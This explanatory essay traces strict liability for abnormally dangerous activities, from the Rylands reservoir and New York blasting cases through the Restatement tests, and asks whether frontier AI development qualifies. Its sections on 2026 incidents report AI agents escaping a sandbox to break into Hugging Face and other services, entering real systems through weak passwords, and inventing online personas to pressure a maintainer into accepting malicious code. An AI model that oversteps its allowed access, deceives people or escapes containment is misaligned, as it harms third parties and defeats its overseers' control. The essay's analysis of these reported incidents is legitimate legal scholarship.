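# The moral grounds of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and whether they extend to AI

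## What is liability without fault, and where does the law impose it?

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, even if one took reasonable care. It is the exception in English-speaking countries, where someone who accidentally injures a stranger normally has to pay only if he or she was careless. For a short list of activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, the injurer may have to pay even if he or she was careful. American lawyers call these activities abnormally dangerous (older writers called them "ultrahazardous"), meaning that they are uncommon and carry a high risk of harm even when done with reasonable care. English and American judges developed much of the doctrine in the nineteenth century, for reservoirs, canals and gunpowder. Legal scholars now dispute whether it should also apply to the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose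 AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

The doctrine belongs to tort, the part of private law under which people can sue over injuries even when they have no contract with the person who injured them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes tort as society's most general legal mechanism for governing serious risks of physical injury. The victim, not the state, brings the case and usually seeks compensation. This is money, called damages, meant to put the victim back where he or she would have been without the injury, as far as money can. In the common-law countries (England, the United States and most places that inherited English law), judges made most of these rules case by case, and legislatures can change them.

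### One explosion under two rules

Under negligence, a person is liable only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. American lawyers often decide how much care is reasonable by using a formula that Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947. Under this formula, a person ought to take a precaution if its burden, B, is smaller than P times L, where L is the size of the loss and P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of that loss.

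The legal economist Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a blasting firm that can put up a safety barrier for $1,000. The barrier reduces the expected harm to others (the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost) from $20,000 to $15,000. This would be the case if, for example, the only thing at risk were a neighbour's house worth $200,000 and the barrier lowered the chance of wrecking it from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Because the barrier prevents $5,000 of expected harm for $1,000, a firm that leaves it out is negligent.

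Now suppose the firm puts the barrier up, no other precaution was worth its cost, and the blast wrecks the house anyway. The neighbour gets nothing from the firm under negligence, but gets $200,000 under strict liability.

If the firm had skipped the barrier, it would have had to pay under both rules. So the choice between them matters only for injurers who were careful and for those whom nobody can prove to have been careless. The second group may well be large. Under negligence the neighbour has to find out what the firm did and then persuade a court that it fell short, whereas under strict liability the neighbour has to prove only that the blast did the damage, and how much.

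Judges have often called strict liability "absolute liability", but that term overstates it because the defendant keeps some defences. For example, a neighbour who ignored a warning siren and walked onto the defendant's site may recover less, or nothing.

### Beasts, then water

Medieval English courts made little attempt to find out what a defendant had intended, and the idea of negligence had barely formed. A man was liable for the harm he caused, whether or not he was at fault. That approach survived into the industrial age in some areas of law, including the law on animals. A farmer whose cattle strayed into a neighbour's corn had to pay for the corn. Someone who kept a lion or a bear had to pay for the people it hurt, however strong the cage. The owner of a dog or a horse was liable in the same way only if he already knew that the particular animal was apt to attack. In *May v Burdett*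 (1846), a woman sued over a monkey bite without alleging carelessness, and the judges held that she did not need to, because the wrong lay in keeping such an animal while knowing it was dangerous.

Twenty years later the same idea turned up in a dispute about water, the House of Lords case *Rylands v Fletcher*. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned a mill and wanted a reservoir to supply it. They left the work to an engineer and a contractor. Beneath the site lay disused coal workings, with five vertical shafts filled long ago with soil and rubbish. It seems that nobody knew the shafts led anywhere. Thomas Fletcher, who was mining coal nearby, had dug through to the same workings. As the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts, ran along the workings and flooded his mine.

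Fletcher first sued for negligence. The engineer and the contractor had noticed the shafts and could have been more careful, but the mill owners had not known of anything wrong. Fletcher probably could not sue the contractors either. According to Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999), the law of the time presumably allowed such claims only from people who had a contract with them. The Court of Exchequer ruled against Fletcher in 1865 by two judges to one.

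The claimant won on appeal in 1866. Mr Justice Blackburn, writing for a unanimous Court of Exchequer Chamber, held that a person who for his own purposes brings onto his land, and keeps there, something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". If it escapes, he is answerable on the face of it for all the damage that naturally follows. Blackburn allowed him an excuse if the escape was the claimant's own fault, or perhaps an act of God. His examples were straying cattle, filth from a neighbour's privy seeping into a cellar, and fumes from an alkali works, and he treated them all alike. Blackburn did not think he was making new law, and some years later he rejected a barrister's suggestion that the question had been open before 1866.

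The House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, upheld Blackburn's judgment in 1868 in two short speeches. Lord Cranworth stated the rule more strongly, saying that the landowner must pay "however careful he may have been". He compared two earlier disputes between mine owners. In one, water had trickled by gravity from an upper mine into a lower one, and the upper owner owed nothing. In the other, the upper owner had pumped up water to work his own mine and it had flowed into his neighbour's, so he had to pay even though he had not been negligent. Lord Cairns agreed with Blackburn but said the rule applied where the owner had put his land to a "non-natural use", a phrase lawyers have disputed ever since.

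The judges of the 1860s knew how dangerous reservoirs could be. In the House of Lords decision *Transco Plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Bingham recalled two catastrophic dam failures, in 1852 and 1864, the second while Fletcher's case was still going through the courts. Rylands's reservoir was also large. A historian who visited it more than a century later found that it was still in use and could hold over four million gallons.

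### Blasting in New York

By then, American judges had been arguing for some time over the same problem in cases involving rock rather than water. In *Hay v. the Cohoes Company*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1849, a company was blasting out a canal on its own land. The explosions threw earth and stones against Hay's house and knocked down his stoop and part of his chimney. The company argued that it had a right to dig there and owed nothing unless it or its workers had been negligent or unskilful. The court made it pay anyway. The judges thought the company's right to dig should give way when it conflicted with Hay's right to the undisturbed possession of his house. They reasoned that if a careful company could destroy a stoop without paying for it, it could also destroy the whole house without paying.

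The court ruled similarly in 1880, in *Heeg v Licht*, after a store of gunpowder blew up and damaged property nearby. But in *Booth v Rome, Watertown and Ogdensburg Railroad* (1893), it required neighbours to prove negligence if a blast only shook their land and threw nothing onto it. The judges said that cities need building and that the law should not hamper owners who improve their property. This distinction lasted 76 years, during which a New Yorker could recover without proving fault for a wall cracked by a flying rock but not for one cracked by the shock wave of the same blast.

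The New York Court of Appeals ended this in *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969). On 27 November 1962, contractors building a tunnel for the city set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. The blast wrecked the garage and, according to the car's owner, a car that was there for repairs. Neither owner tried to prove that the contractors had been careless. The trial judge awarded Spano about $4,400 and the car's owner $329, but two appeal courts reversed the awards, relying on *Booth*.

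When Chief Judge Fuld overruled *Booth*, the overwhelming majority of American states had already adopted strict liability for blasting. His main point was that the judges of 1893 had misunderstood the dispute. They had written as though the neighbour wanted to stop the railroad from blasting, when he only wanted payment for the damage to his property. Nobody in *Spano* doubted that the contractors were allowed to dig a tunnel. The question was whether they or the neighbour should bear the cost of the damage. Since blasting carries a substantial risk however carefully people do it, the New York Court of Appeals saw no reason to let anyone impose that risk on neighbours without paying for the damage that results.

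### The American tests

Except in blasting cases, American courts were slow to accept *Rylands*. According to Boston, two states accepted the English rule almost at once, but New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey then rejected it in the 1870s, apparently because they thought it made owners liable whenever anything escaped from their control. By the 1930s nearly half the states had adopted the rule or some version of it.

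At that point the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, tried to write the doctrine down. The Institute publishes Restatements, books that set out judge-made law as numbered rules with commentary. No court has to follow them, but courts cite them constantly and often adopt their wording. Green (2011) recounts in *Symposium, Flying Trampolines and Falling Bookcases* that a single scholar used to write the whole text on a subject, with Francis Bohlen writing the First Restatement of Torts and William Prosser the Second.

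Bohlen's version, which came out in 1938, had two conditions. An activity was ultrahazardous if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was not a matter of common usage. Prosser preferred a list. Section 520 of the Second Restatement, in its final form of 1977, gives courts six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

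- (a) whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
- (b) how likely it is that the harm, if it comes, will be great;
- (c) whether reasonable care is unable to eliminate the risk;
- (d) how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- (e) whether the activity is out of place where the defendant carries it on;
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

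Officially a court weighs all six factors, and none is indispensable. In practice (c) usually decided the case. Boston read roughly 100 decisions from thirty-five years and found that claimants hardly ever won, nearly always because the judge thought reasonable care would have dealt with the danger. Judges reached that result partly by asking whether care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, although Prosser had written "eliminate". They also tended to describe the activity broadly. No amount of care makes a leaking petrol tank safe, but a judge who calls the activity "storing petrol underground" can say that care would have prevented the leak. Boston concluded that the doctrine was nearly extinct.

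The Third Restatement, of 2010, returned to two conditions. Under its section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if

1. it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
2. it is not an activity of common usage.

The list no longer includes location and value to the community as separate factors. Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity, because it is dangerous even when people do it carefully, and few people do it.

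An activity can escape strict liability if it is in "common usage", a category that is wider than it sounds. Driving counts as common because a large fraction of the community drives. An activity that only one firm carries on can also count if it is pervasive in the community, so a gas company with pipes under every street may escape strict liability. Shavell lists activities that courts have treated as common, including operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks. Courts have split on spraying pesticides. Shavell thinks it is a mistake to require that an activity be uncommon, because this exempts dangerous activities precisely when they are widespread. The list of activities that are subject to strict liability is short, and new entries are rare. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) still gives wild animals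 and explosives in populated areas as the standard examples, and describes courts as quite hesitant to add to them.

### What the victim still has to prove

Even when an activity counts as abnormally dangerous, section 519 of the Second Restatement limits strict liability to the kind of harm whose possibility makes it so. If a lorry full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian must prove negligence, like anyone else hit by a lorry.

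Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. American law students remember this limit from *Foster v Preston Mill Company*, which the Supreme Court of Washington State decided in 1954. A logging company was blasting more than two miles from a mink farm to clear a path for a road. The noise and vibration frightened the mother mink, and they killed their young. Blasting was subject to strict liability and had caused the loss, but the farmer could not recover on that basis. People regard blasting as exceptionally dangerous because it throws rocks and shakes buildings apart, not because it might upset mink two miles away. The court attributed the loss to the animals' nervous disposition.

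The victim also has to show that the activity caused the harm. Spano's main witness was a contractor who rented part of her building. He heard an explosion at about noon while working some three blocks away, and returned a few hours later to find a cracked wall, a broken window and a floor that had popped up. The defendants' expert blamed poor maintenance and the building's age. The lower court had dismissed the claim because she had not proved negligence, without deciding what caused the damage. So although Spano's appeal changed New York law, the New York Court of Appeals sent the case back, leaving her $4,400 claim unresolved.

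### Other countries, other lists

English courts have been narrowing the rule in *Rylands* for decades. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery had let a chemical get into Cambridge's water supply. The House of Lords held that the tannery did not have to pay because it could not reasonably have foreseen that sort of harm. This requirement brings back part of the test for fault that strict liability was supposed to leave out, but a firm that could have foreseen the harm must still pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

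In *Transco* a water pipe serving a block of flats failed without anyone's negligence. The leak went unnoticed for a long time and washed away an embankment that supported a high-pressure gas main. The gas company secured the main and tried to recover the cost from the council, but lost. According to the Estates Gazette, the judges regarded an ordinary domestic water supply as a natural use of land, even with a rather large pipe. They limited the rule in *Rylands* to things that a defendant ought to have recognised as exceptionally dangerous if they escaped, however unlikely the escape. They also ruled out claims for personal injury under the rule in English law. Lord Hoffmann thought it relevant that property owners very commonly insure against damage to their property, in a passage reproduced in *Insurance between neighbours*, an article on a later fire case.

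Narrowing the rule in *Rylands* seems to have made little practical difference in England. Lord Bingham doubted that anyone had won on *Rylands* alone in 60 years of reported cases. Parliament had meanwhile passed statutes for particular dangers, including one that makes water companies strictly liable, with some exceptions, for escapes from their pipes.

Australia's High Court went further in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), where it abolished *Rylands* as a separate rule and absorbed it into negligence. Sparks from a contractor's welding had set fire to insulating material, and the fire destroyed a large stock of frozen vegetables. The majority found the rule hard to interpret and already much weakened, and believed that most people who could win under it would also win in negligence. The port authority still had to pay, because the judges held that it owed its neighbours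 a duty to see that its contractor took care.

German judges rarely face the question in this form. The civil code makes fault the general basis of liability, with a minor exception for certain animals, so the legislature has to create strict liability by statute, one activity at a time. It has done so for railways, nuclear plants and motor vehicles. In American law, by contrast, driving is the textbook example of an activity too common to qualify. French judges have gone further than the German legislature and hold people strictly liable for harm done by things in their control. The leading case, from 1930, concerned a delivery truck that hit a girl. Shavell reviewed the codes of many other countries and found none that exempts dangerous activities from strict liability because they are common.

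He believes that Bohlen's advisers invented the exemption in the 1930s. Boston traces it to England, where judges after 1868 came to read "non-natural" as meaning out of the ordinary. Both accounts have some support. An English court said in 1913 that the rule required some special use of land, beyond the ordinary. But in *Cambridge Water* the Lords refused to treat chemical storage as natural merely because every tannery did it, whereas an American court could easily have exempted it.

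Lawyers in different countries disagree about which careful people should pay for much the same accidents, and in Australia about whether any should under a rule of this kind. The judges who favour such a rule have mostly appealed to a sense of justice without saying much about where it comes from. Blackburn wrote that his principle "seems" just, and Cranworth found it "obviously only just". In 2003 Lord Bingham's first reason for keeping *Rylands* was that liability without fault seems right in some cases, however few. Rylands had left his reservoir to people whose job it was to build one, and he did not know that the shafts led to a mine. These appeals to justice do not explain why he should pay if he did nothing careless.

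## Does developing frontier AI meet the legal test for an abnormally dangerous activity?

As of December 2026, no court seems to have held that developing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. Whether one should depends a good deal on which part of the work caused the harm, because the American tests fit a company's internal use of a model best and its release worst. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do at least three things that could hurt strangers. They train a model by adjusting the billions of numbers (called weights) that determine its behaviour. They run it inside the company. They also release it, either by letting customers use it over the internet or by publishing the weights for anyone to copy.

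Developers may use their own models more than outsiders realise. According to Ramakrishnan, they use their most powerful models to do AI research and to test and monitor other models, and may one day use them to trade on financial markets. Much of this work involves agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating software, for example by writing and running code or browsing the web.

### Dynamite, tigers and reactors

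Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because the people who build it admit they do not know what good or harm it can do. She compares AI to nuclear power. Congress expected great benefits from reactors but recognised that ordinary insurance could not cover the worst accidents, so in the Price-Anderson Act it arranged insurance for the operators and capped their liability. Henson would like a similar scheme for AI. The nuclear scheme is little help to judges as a precedent, because legislators created it and could attach whatever conditions they liked.

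Weil's 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. (His law review article on the subject, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due out in 2027.) His main objection to negligence is that courts examine too few of the defendant's choices. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that does all the standard testing before a release will probably not be liable if someone gets around the safeguards and runs a massive scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The court would not examine the decision to train and deploy a system that its developers poorly understand.

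The SUV is an awkward example, though, because driving is too common to qualify for strict liability. Weil's argument requires that developing AI resemble keeping a tiger rather than driving an SUV.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, relies on developers' own descriptions of models that are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems, and of guardrails that are bound to be imperfect. If some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever the developer does, Porcaro sees no reason to treat developing these models differently from blasting or handling nuclear waste. Under strict liability, judges and juries would also no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care looks like. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’* (The Conversation, November 2026), also compares AI to explosives, and argues that strict liability would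 shift risk from the public to the companies "seeking fortunes".

These arguments depend on the claim that a serious risk remains after reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for companies that build or use agents if care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Until 2026, people had to answer mostly by speculating.

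### Agents that broke into other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in what it believed was a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agents found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share code. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) puts the number of agents in the hundreds. According to Reuters, as cited by Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had breached several other services. The reported loss, answers to a hacking benchmark, was fairly small.

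OpenAI called this "the most severe activity of this kind that we have identified", in a statement quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The company said a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible, and that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported a similar failure. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw*, a legal commentary on the summer's incidents, reports that an outside partner had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. Three Anthropic models were doing hacking exercises there on networks they treated as simulated. One model got into the real systems of three organisations by exploiting weak passwords and access points that required no login. Two of the organisations learned of it only when Anthropic called them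 months later.

A week later, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that it had found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 test sessions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online personas to pressure its maintainer. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the sandbox had not failed.

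There may be more such incidents. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to suspend new signups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. Dickinson Wright also lists an Australian government website containing health information as a target of agents, and mentions reported attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

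### What kind of harm?

Mondaq's commentary applies the Second Restatement's six factors to the incidents and concludes that it "isn't a close call". This is much too confident, starting with its treatment of harm. The agents stole credentials and got into real systems, which the commentary treats as a high risk of great harm. But factor (a) is about harm to people, their land or their belongings, and section 20 of the Third Restatement requires a risk of physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to tangible property. Copying the answers to a benchmark is neither. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage rather than financial loss or stolen data, though he thinks they could extend it where a cyberattack also does physical damage.

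It is not hard to imagine an agent launching such an attack and shutting down a city's power grid or an emergency room's computers. Developers' frequent warnings about such harm also make it easier for a claimant to prove that it was foreseeable. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, these included models gaining access to third parties' systems and people using models to develop weapons. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company as saying that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

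The mink farmer lost because strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous, and the same limit would apply to AI. Even if a judge accepted that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous because a model could help someone start a pandemic, that would not help Hugging Face recover the cost of cleaning up its servers, which is a different kind of harm. To win, a hacking victim would have to show that hacking by agents itself creates an abnormal danger of physical harm, and the incidents so far provide little evidence of that.

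Training looks different from internal use here. A training run is a long calculation in a data centre, and in most imaginable accidents nobody outside gets hurt until someone runs, steals or releases the finished model. Stored gunpowder can explode by itself, as Licht's did in New York, but weights on a disk do nothing until someone runs them. The exception is the part of training in which the developer runs the model as an agent and adjusts it based on its performance. An agent that escaped then could do the same damage as one that escaped during a test, and a court would have no reason to treat the two escapes differently.

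### Would care have been enough?

Defence lawyers could give the usual reply to two of the summer's three disclosures, that reasonable care would have dealt with the danger. Anthropic's partner left a network connection open, and if checking it would have kept the agents in, reasonable care would have helped. Porcaro calls the OpenAI breach a perfect example for his argument, but he also describes it as a test of an advanced model "with few safeguards". Both incidents sound like ordinary negligence. That may help the victims, who could sue for negligence if they can prove it, but it makes the incidents weaker evidence for strict liability.

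Mondaq's commentary is right that the British results are harder to dismiss, since the agents exceeded their instructions while the test setup was working as designed. A judge might still say that the Institute could have kept them offline. The answer probably depends on how the judge describes the activity, as it did with leaking petrol tanks. Care can make "testing a model" fairly safe, but "running agents that can use the internet" is harder to make safe, because agents without outside access can't do much of the work that developers want done.

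There is some evidence that care falls short in this second sense. Krishnan's report on a September 2026 Senate subcommittee hearing covers testimony from Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models. Painter said that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says in its filing that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. It warns that people might get round its automated filters and monitoring, that someone might switch them off by accident, and that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing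 warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously.

Statements like these would support a claimant's case, but less strongly than they seem to. Companies about to sell shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, partly so that investors cannot later claim they weren't warned. A company can admit that it cannot guarantee its safeguards without admitting that a highly significant risk remains when they work as intended. Blasters do not guarantee their precautions either, but courts classified blasting as abnormally dangerous because of long experience with flying rock and cracked walls, whereas AI agents have a record of a few months.

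The Third Restatement also requires that the risk remain when everyone involved, including victims and users, takes reasonable care. Anthropic could point out that its model got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points. The condition matters even more for a released model, because much of the danger comes from customers who use it to commit fraud or write malware. Those customers are not taking reasonable care, so the claimant cannot count the risk they create and has to rely on the harm the model would do in the hands of careful users.

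The Third Restatement dropped the remaining two of the six factors. Factor (e), whether the activity is out of place where the defendant carries it on, was meant for activities like blasting in a city. Mondaq's commentary applies it to models that were built for business use and became tools for intrusion, but that has nothing to do with location. A better analogy to blasting in a city might be testing hacking agents on computers that are connected to everyone else's. Factor (f) is the activity's value to the community. Mondaq's commentary says the tests were not worth the danger to third parties who never agreed to them, but it doesn't consider the tests' purpose. Developers test whether a model can hack partly to decide whether it is safe to release, and a judge would probably count that as a benefit to the community.

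### Selling a dangerous thing

Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main rule for AI, raises three doctrinal objections to the theory. One is that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), a claim against a gun maker, the Supreme Court of Oregon held that the danger must be "inherent in the activity itself" rather than arise from improper use. The Third Restatement's commentary takes the same view of gun sales. On this reasoning, a developer whose model a customer uses to hack a bank is like a gun maker whose gun a buyer uses in a shooting.

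This is a strong objection to strict liability for publishing weights, because the developer cannot control what people do with them afterwards. It is weaker where customers use the model over the internet, because the developer keeps the model and runs it on computers it owns or rents. If a customer's agent attacks someone, the developer's own operation produces each step of the attack. Porcaro would make the hosting company and the user each liable for the whole loss. The reasoning in *Burkett* also assumes that somebody used the thing improperly. If a customer asks an agent to tidy up a database and it breaks into a stranger's server instead, the customer has not used it improperly. Whether a developer should answer for what users do on purpose is a separate question about causation. According to Dickinson Wright, one large provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible"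 for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can settle whether the provider or the customer pays, but it cannot normally take away the claim of a stranger who never signed it.

The objection does not apply to an escape from an internal test. OpenAI had not sold its research model to anyone and was running the agents itself for its own purposes, much as a blasting firm sets off its own dynamite. Ramakrishnan accepts that serious risks may arise during development and internal use, and that a good set of liability rules would have to deal with them, and his argument from *Burkett* gives no reason to exempt them. The fact that an outside partner misconfigured its test would not help Anthropic much either, since Rylands had to pay even though contractors built his reservoir.

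On this point, the British tests are a less clear case for strict liability, because the AI Security Institute ran the agents. Anthropic and OpenAI had only supplied the models, so their position is again like the gun maker's. Mondaq's commentary nonetheless calls these tests the cleaner case because no sandbox failed.

Theft of the weights falls somewhere in between, because training and storing them is the developer's own activity but the harm comes through a thief. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can enable misuse by failing to protect its weights from insiders or hostile states. In *Bridges v Parrish* (2013) the Supreme Court of North Carolina said that someone who merely possesses a legal but dangerous object is not automatically liable when a third party takes it and uses it illegally. Under that rule the victim would have to prove that the developer's security was careless.

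### When everyone has one

Ramakrishnan's next objection is about the common-usage condition. He expects more and more developers, including foreign ones, to be able to build models with highly dangerous capabilities, which would make it harder to call developing such models uncommon. He cites an April 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that within a year and a half there would be open-source Chinese models with hacking skills like those of Anthropic's newest model.

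But whether frontier AI development is common depends on who counts as doing it. Ramakrishnan himself describes the frontier as a handful of companies that together spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if there were thirty, training frontier models would still be much rarer than blasting, which has been classed as abnormally dangerous for well over a century. People who use chatbots are not training models, just as people who benefit from tunnels are not blasting. A developer's better argument is to compare itself with a gas company that has pipes under every street. That comparison suits a released model that millions of people use at work and at home, but not a research model that nobody outside the company has used.

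Internal use is more likely to become common than training is, because many ordinary firms now run agents. A judge could reasonably find that running an office agent is common but running hundreds of agents on hacking tasks is not. Mondaq's commentary argues that agents attacking real networks on their own initiative are nothing like the ordinary operation of software. But that describes the accident, and almost any activity is uncommon if its description includes the accident. Driving, for example, would be uncommon if it were defined as driving that runs people over.

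Aviation may show what happens to strict liability as a technology spreads. *Product liability*, the Indian paper DT Next's reprint of a New York Times editorial from autumn 2026, says that lawmakers imposed strict liability on flying in its early days, and credits the point to the law professor Bryan Choi. Judges applying the common-usage condition could stop treating a technology as abnormally dangerous as it spreads, so a developer might be strictly liable for a model in one decade and not for a more dangerous one in the next. It is not obvious why a risk should matter less because many people impose it, though some philosophers have an answer that depends on how far people expose one another to similar risks.

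### Which capabilities are abnormal?

Not every use of a frontier model is like blasting, so a supporter of strict liability might limit it to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and leave harm from other capabilities, such as sending emails, to negligence. Ramakrishnan doubts that judges could draw the line. He imagines a model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure without human help, one that could kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. If that model is abnormally dangerous, a judge would still have to decide whether the same is true of a model that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or one that can find them only in simple code. All three have the same skill and differ in how much harm one can expect from them. A judge who draws a line between them is deciding how much caution and how strong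 a justification their release required. Ramakrishnan thinks judges would address those questions more openly in a negligence case.

A model's ability to hack also helps people defend computer systems. If many models can hack, publishing one more might help defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would then lose most of its appeal, because judges applying it could not consider that benefit.

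This is a serious problem for a rule about release, because the same model goes to nurses, accountants and criminals, and a claimant must say which of its thousands of skills made it abnormal. It is less of a problem for internal use, where the judge can look at what the company was doing when things went wrong, including how many agents it was running, what tasks they had, which safeguards were switched off and what access they had to the outside world. The line would still be rough, but the law already draws rough lines between explosives and firecrackers, and between a lion and a bad-tempered dog, and judges have tolerated the borderline cases.

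Legislatures could also set a threshold. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose how they guard against the misuse of extremely dangerous capabilities, so lawmakers there have already had to define such capabilities. Those laws do not settle who is liable for harm, but they make it harder to argue that no workable definition exists.

For training, the main difficulty in drawing the line is timing. Developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it after some or all of its training. If the legal classification depended on the model's capabilities, a company could begin an ordinary activity and discover halfway through that it had become abnormally dangerous.

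### Courts and legislatures at the end of 2026

Several people have sued AI companies for "strict liability", but in the main cases so far the phrase refers to product liability, not liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Under product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm even if the victim cannot prove carelessness, but the victim must prove that the product was defective, whether through a flaw in manufacture, a bad design or a missing warning. Liability for abnormally dangerous activities doesn't require a defect, so a blaster has to pay for damage to a neighbour's garage even if the dynamite worked perfectly. Claims of defective design are also often close to negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks that arguably the only strict version of the design test is the one based on what consumers expect of the product.

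In the best-known case, *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son formed an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot and killed himself. The company argued that a chatbot is a service, not a product. In May 2025 the judge let the claims go forward. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, she did so because they concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* reports that the court treated the app as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the ruling established only that such a claim could proceed.

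Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, and National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) reads the strict liability count as a claim that ChatGPT is a defective product. A woman who sued xAI over sexually explicit images that its chatbot made of her also pleaded strict liability for defective design, defective manufacture and failure to warn. Even complete victories in these cases would not establish whether AI development is an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting.

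Product liability would also be a poor fit for the companies whose systems the agents broke into. Hugging Face would struggle to bring a claim because OpenAI had not put its research model on the market. Mondaq's cyberlaw commentary instead reasons that these companies never bought, deployed or relied on the product, which is not quite right, since a pedestrian can sue the maker of a car with defective brakes. When a model is not on the market, its escape falls outside the seller exemption but also tends to fall outside product liability, which leaves the victim with negligence unless a court accepts the newer theory.

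Bills in Congress, like the lawsuits, have relied on product liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would let individuals, classes of claimants and attorneys general sue AI developers under federal law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026), they could sue on the traditional product liability grounds of defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty.

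After the summer's break-ins, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as making both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Krishnan reports that Hawley was pushing for "strict developer liability", but the bill does not impose strict liability in the legal sense. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage, and a developer for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). A developer that had installed every reasonable safeguard would owe nothing under the bill, however much damage its agents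 did. Hawley has described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*), which would be a much tougher rule than the one he has proposed. The bill was still pending in November.

State legislatures could go further, since tort is mostly state law and legislatures aren't bound by precedent. A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, which did not pass that session, would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries that their models cause to people who weren't using them. The bill came closer than the federal bills to what Weil and Porcaro want, and it would have covered victims like Hugging Face if their loss counted as an injury.

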